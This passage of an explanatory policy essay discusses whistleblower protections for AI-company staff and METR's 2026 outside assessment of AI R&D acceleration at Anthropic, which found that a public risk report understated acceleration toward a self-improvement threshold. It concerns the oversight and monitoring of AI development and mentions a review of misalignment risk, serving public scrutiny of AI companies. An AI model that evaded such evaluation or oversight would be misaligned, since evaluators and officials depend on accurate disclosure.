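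The European rules may cover some forecasts indirectly. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could report that her company had ignored a risk its own researchers considered serious. Her report would be about the company's failure to assess the risk, not her own estimate of it.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies said in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise risk-related concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. SB 53 adopted part of this idea by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but only for the kinds of concern the law covers.

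It is too early to know whether these laws make employees more candid. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports each year, starting in 2027. Experience with an older American law suggests that cases can be hard to win. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report corporate fraud, but the legal scholar Richard Moberly found that in its first three years, the Labor Department's investigators decided only 3.6% of cases in the employee's favour. Some of the complaints may have been weak, but an employee with $1 million in unvested shares would still be taking a big risk by relying on such a law.

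### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside evaluator can ask a company for evidence without any employee risking her job. Anthropic allowed METR to do this in 2026, on a question that affects how quickly the dangers of AI could grow. Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger security and closer monitoring once AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure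 exceeded two. METR used the private numbers to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

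The public statement would have been equally accurate whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2, so officials who read it could not tell that Anthropic was so close to its own threshold or that it thought it might have passed it. The summary left out that doubt, as the civil servant had by omitting "but cannot be excluded". However, Anthropic had invited METR in and shown it the private version.

METR then made its own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, it studied training data, internal surveys and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though these members would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

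Readers can't fully check this conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that something was missing and whether its findings depended on it, but not what it was. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the published test scores were also consistent with a speed-up of only 1.4 times, if one model's unusually large training run had caused a single jump. METR's defenders replied that the redacted evidence was stronger than the published scores, which may be true, but readers who haven't seen that evidence can't verify it.

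Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

Redactions affected METR's other 2026 reviews less. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose redactions mostly did not matter to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave Anthropic the right to veto publication of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's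 Risk Report*, also written for METR, but the company removed nothing. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The November assessment drew on far more sensitive material, so Anthropic had more to redact.

Outside evaluators' access also depends on the company's goodwill. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies provide the access and computing credits it needs. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism, although METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest it resisted this pressure.

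The assessment may have helped change what Anthropic told the public. Days after METR published it, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic had already planned to report its status, so it might have said this without the assessment.

Officials could learn more by reading the full assessment in confidence, which would keep useful details from rivals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi urged Congress to subpoena it. A subpoena might work once, but other companies could then refuse to give evaluators access unless the law required it.
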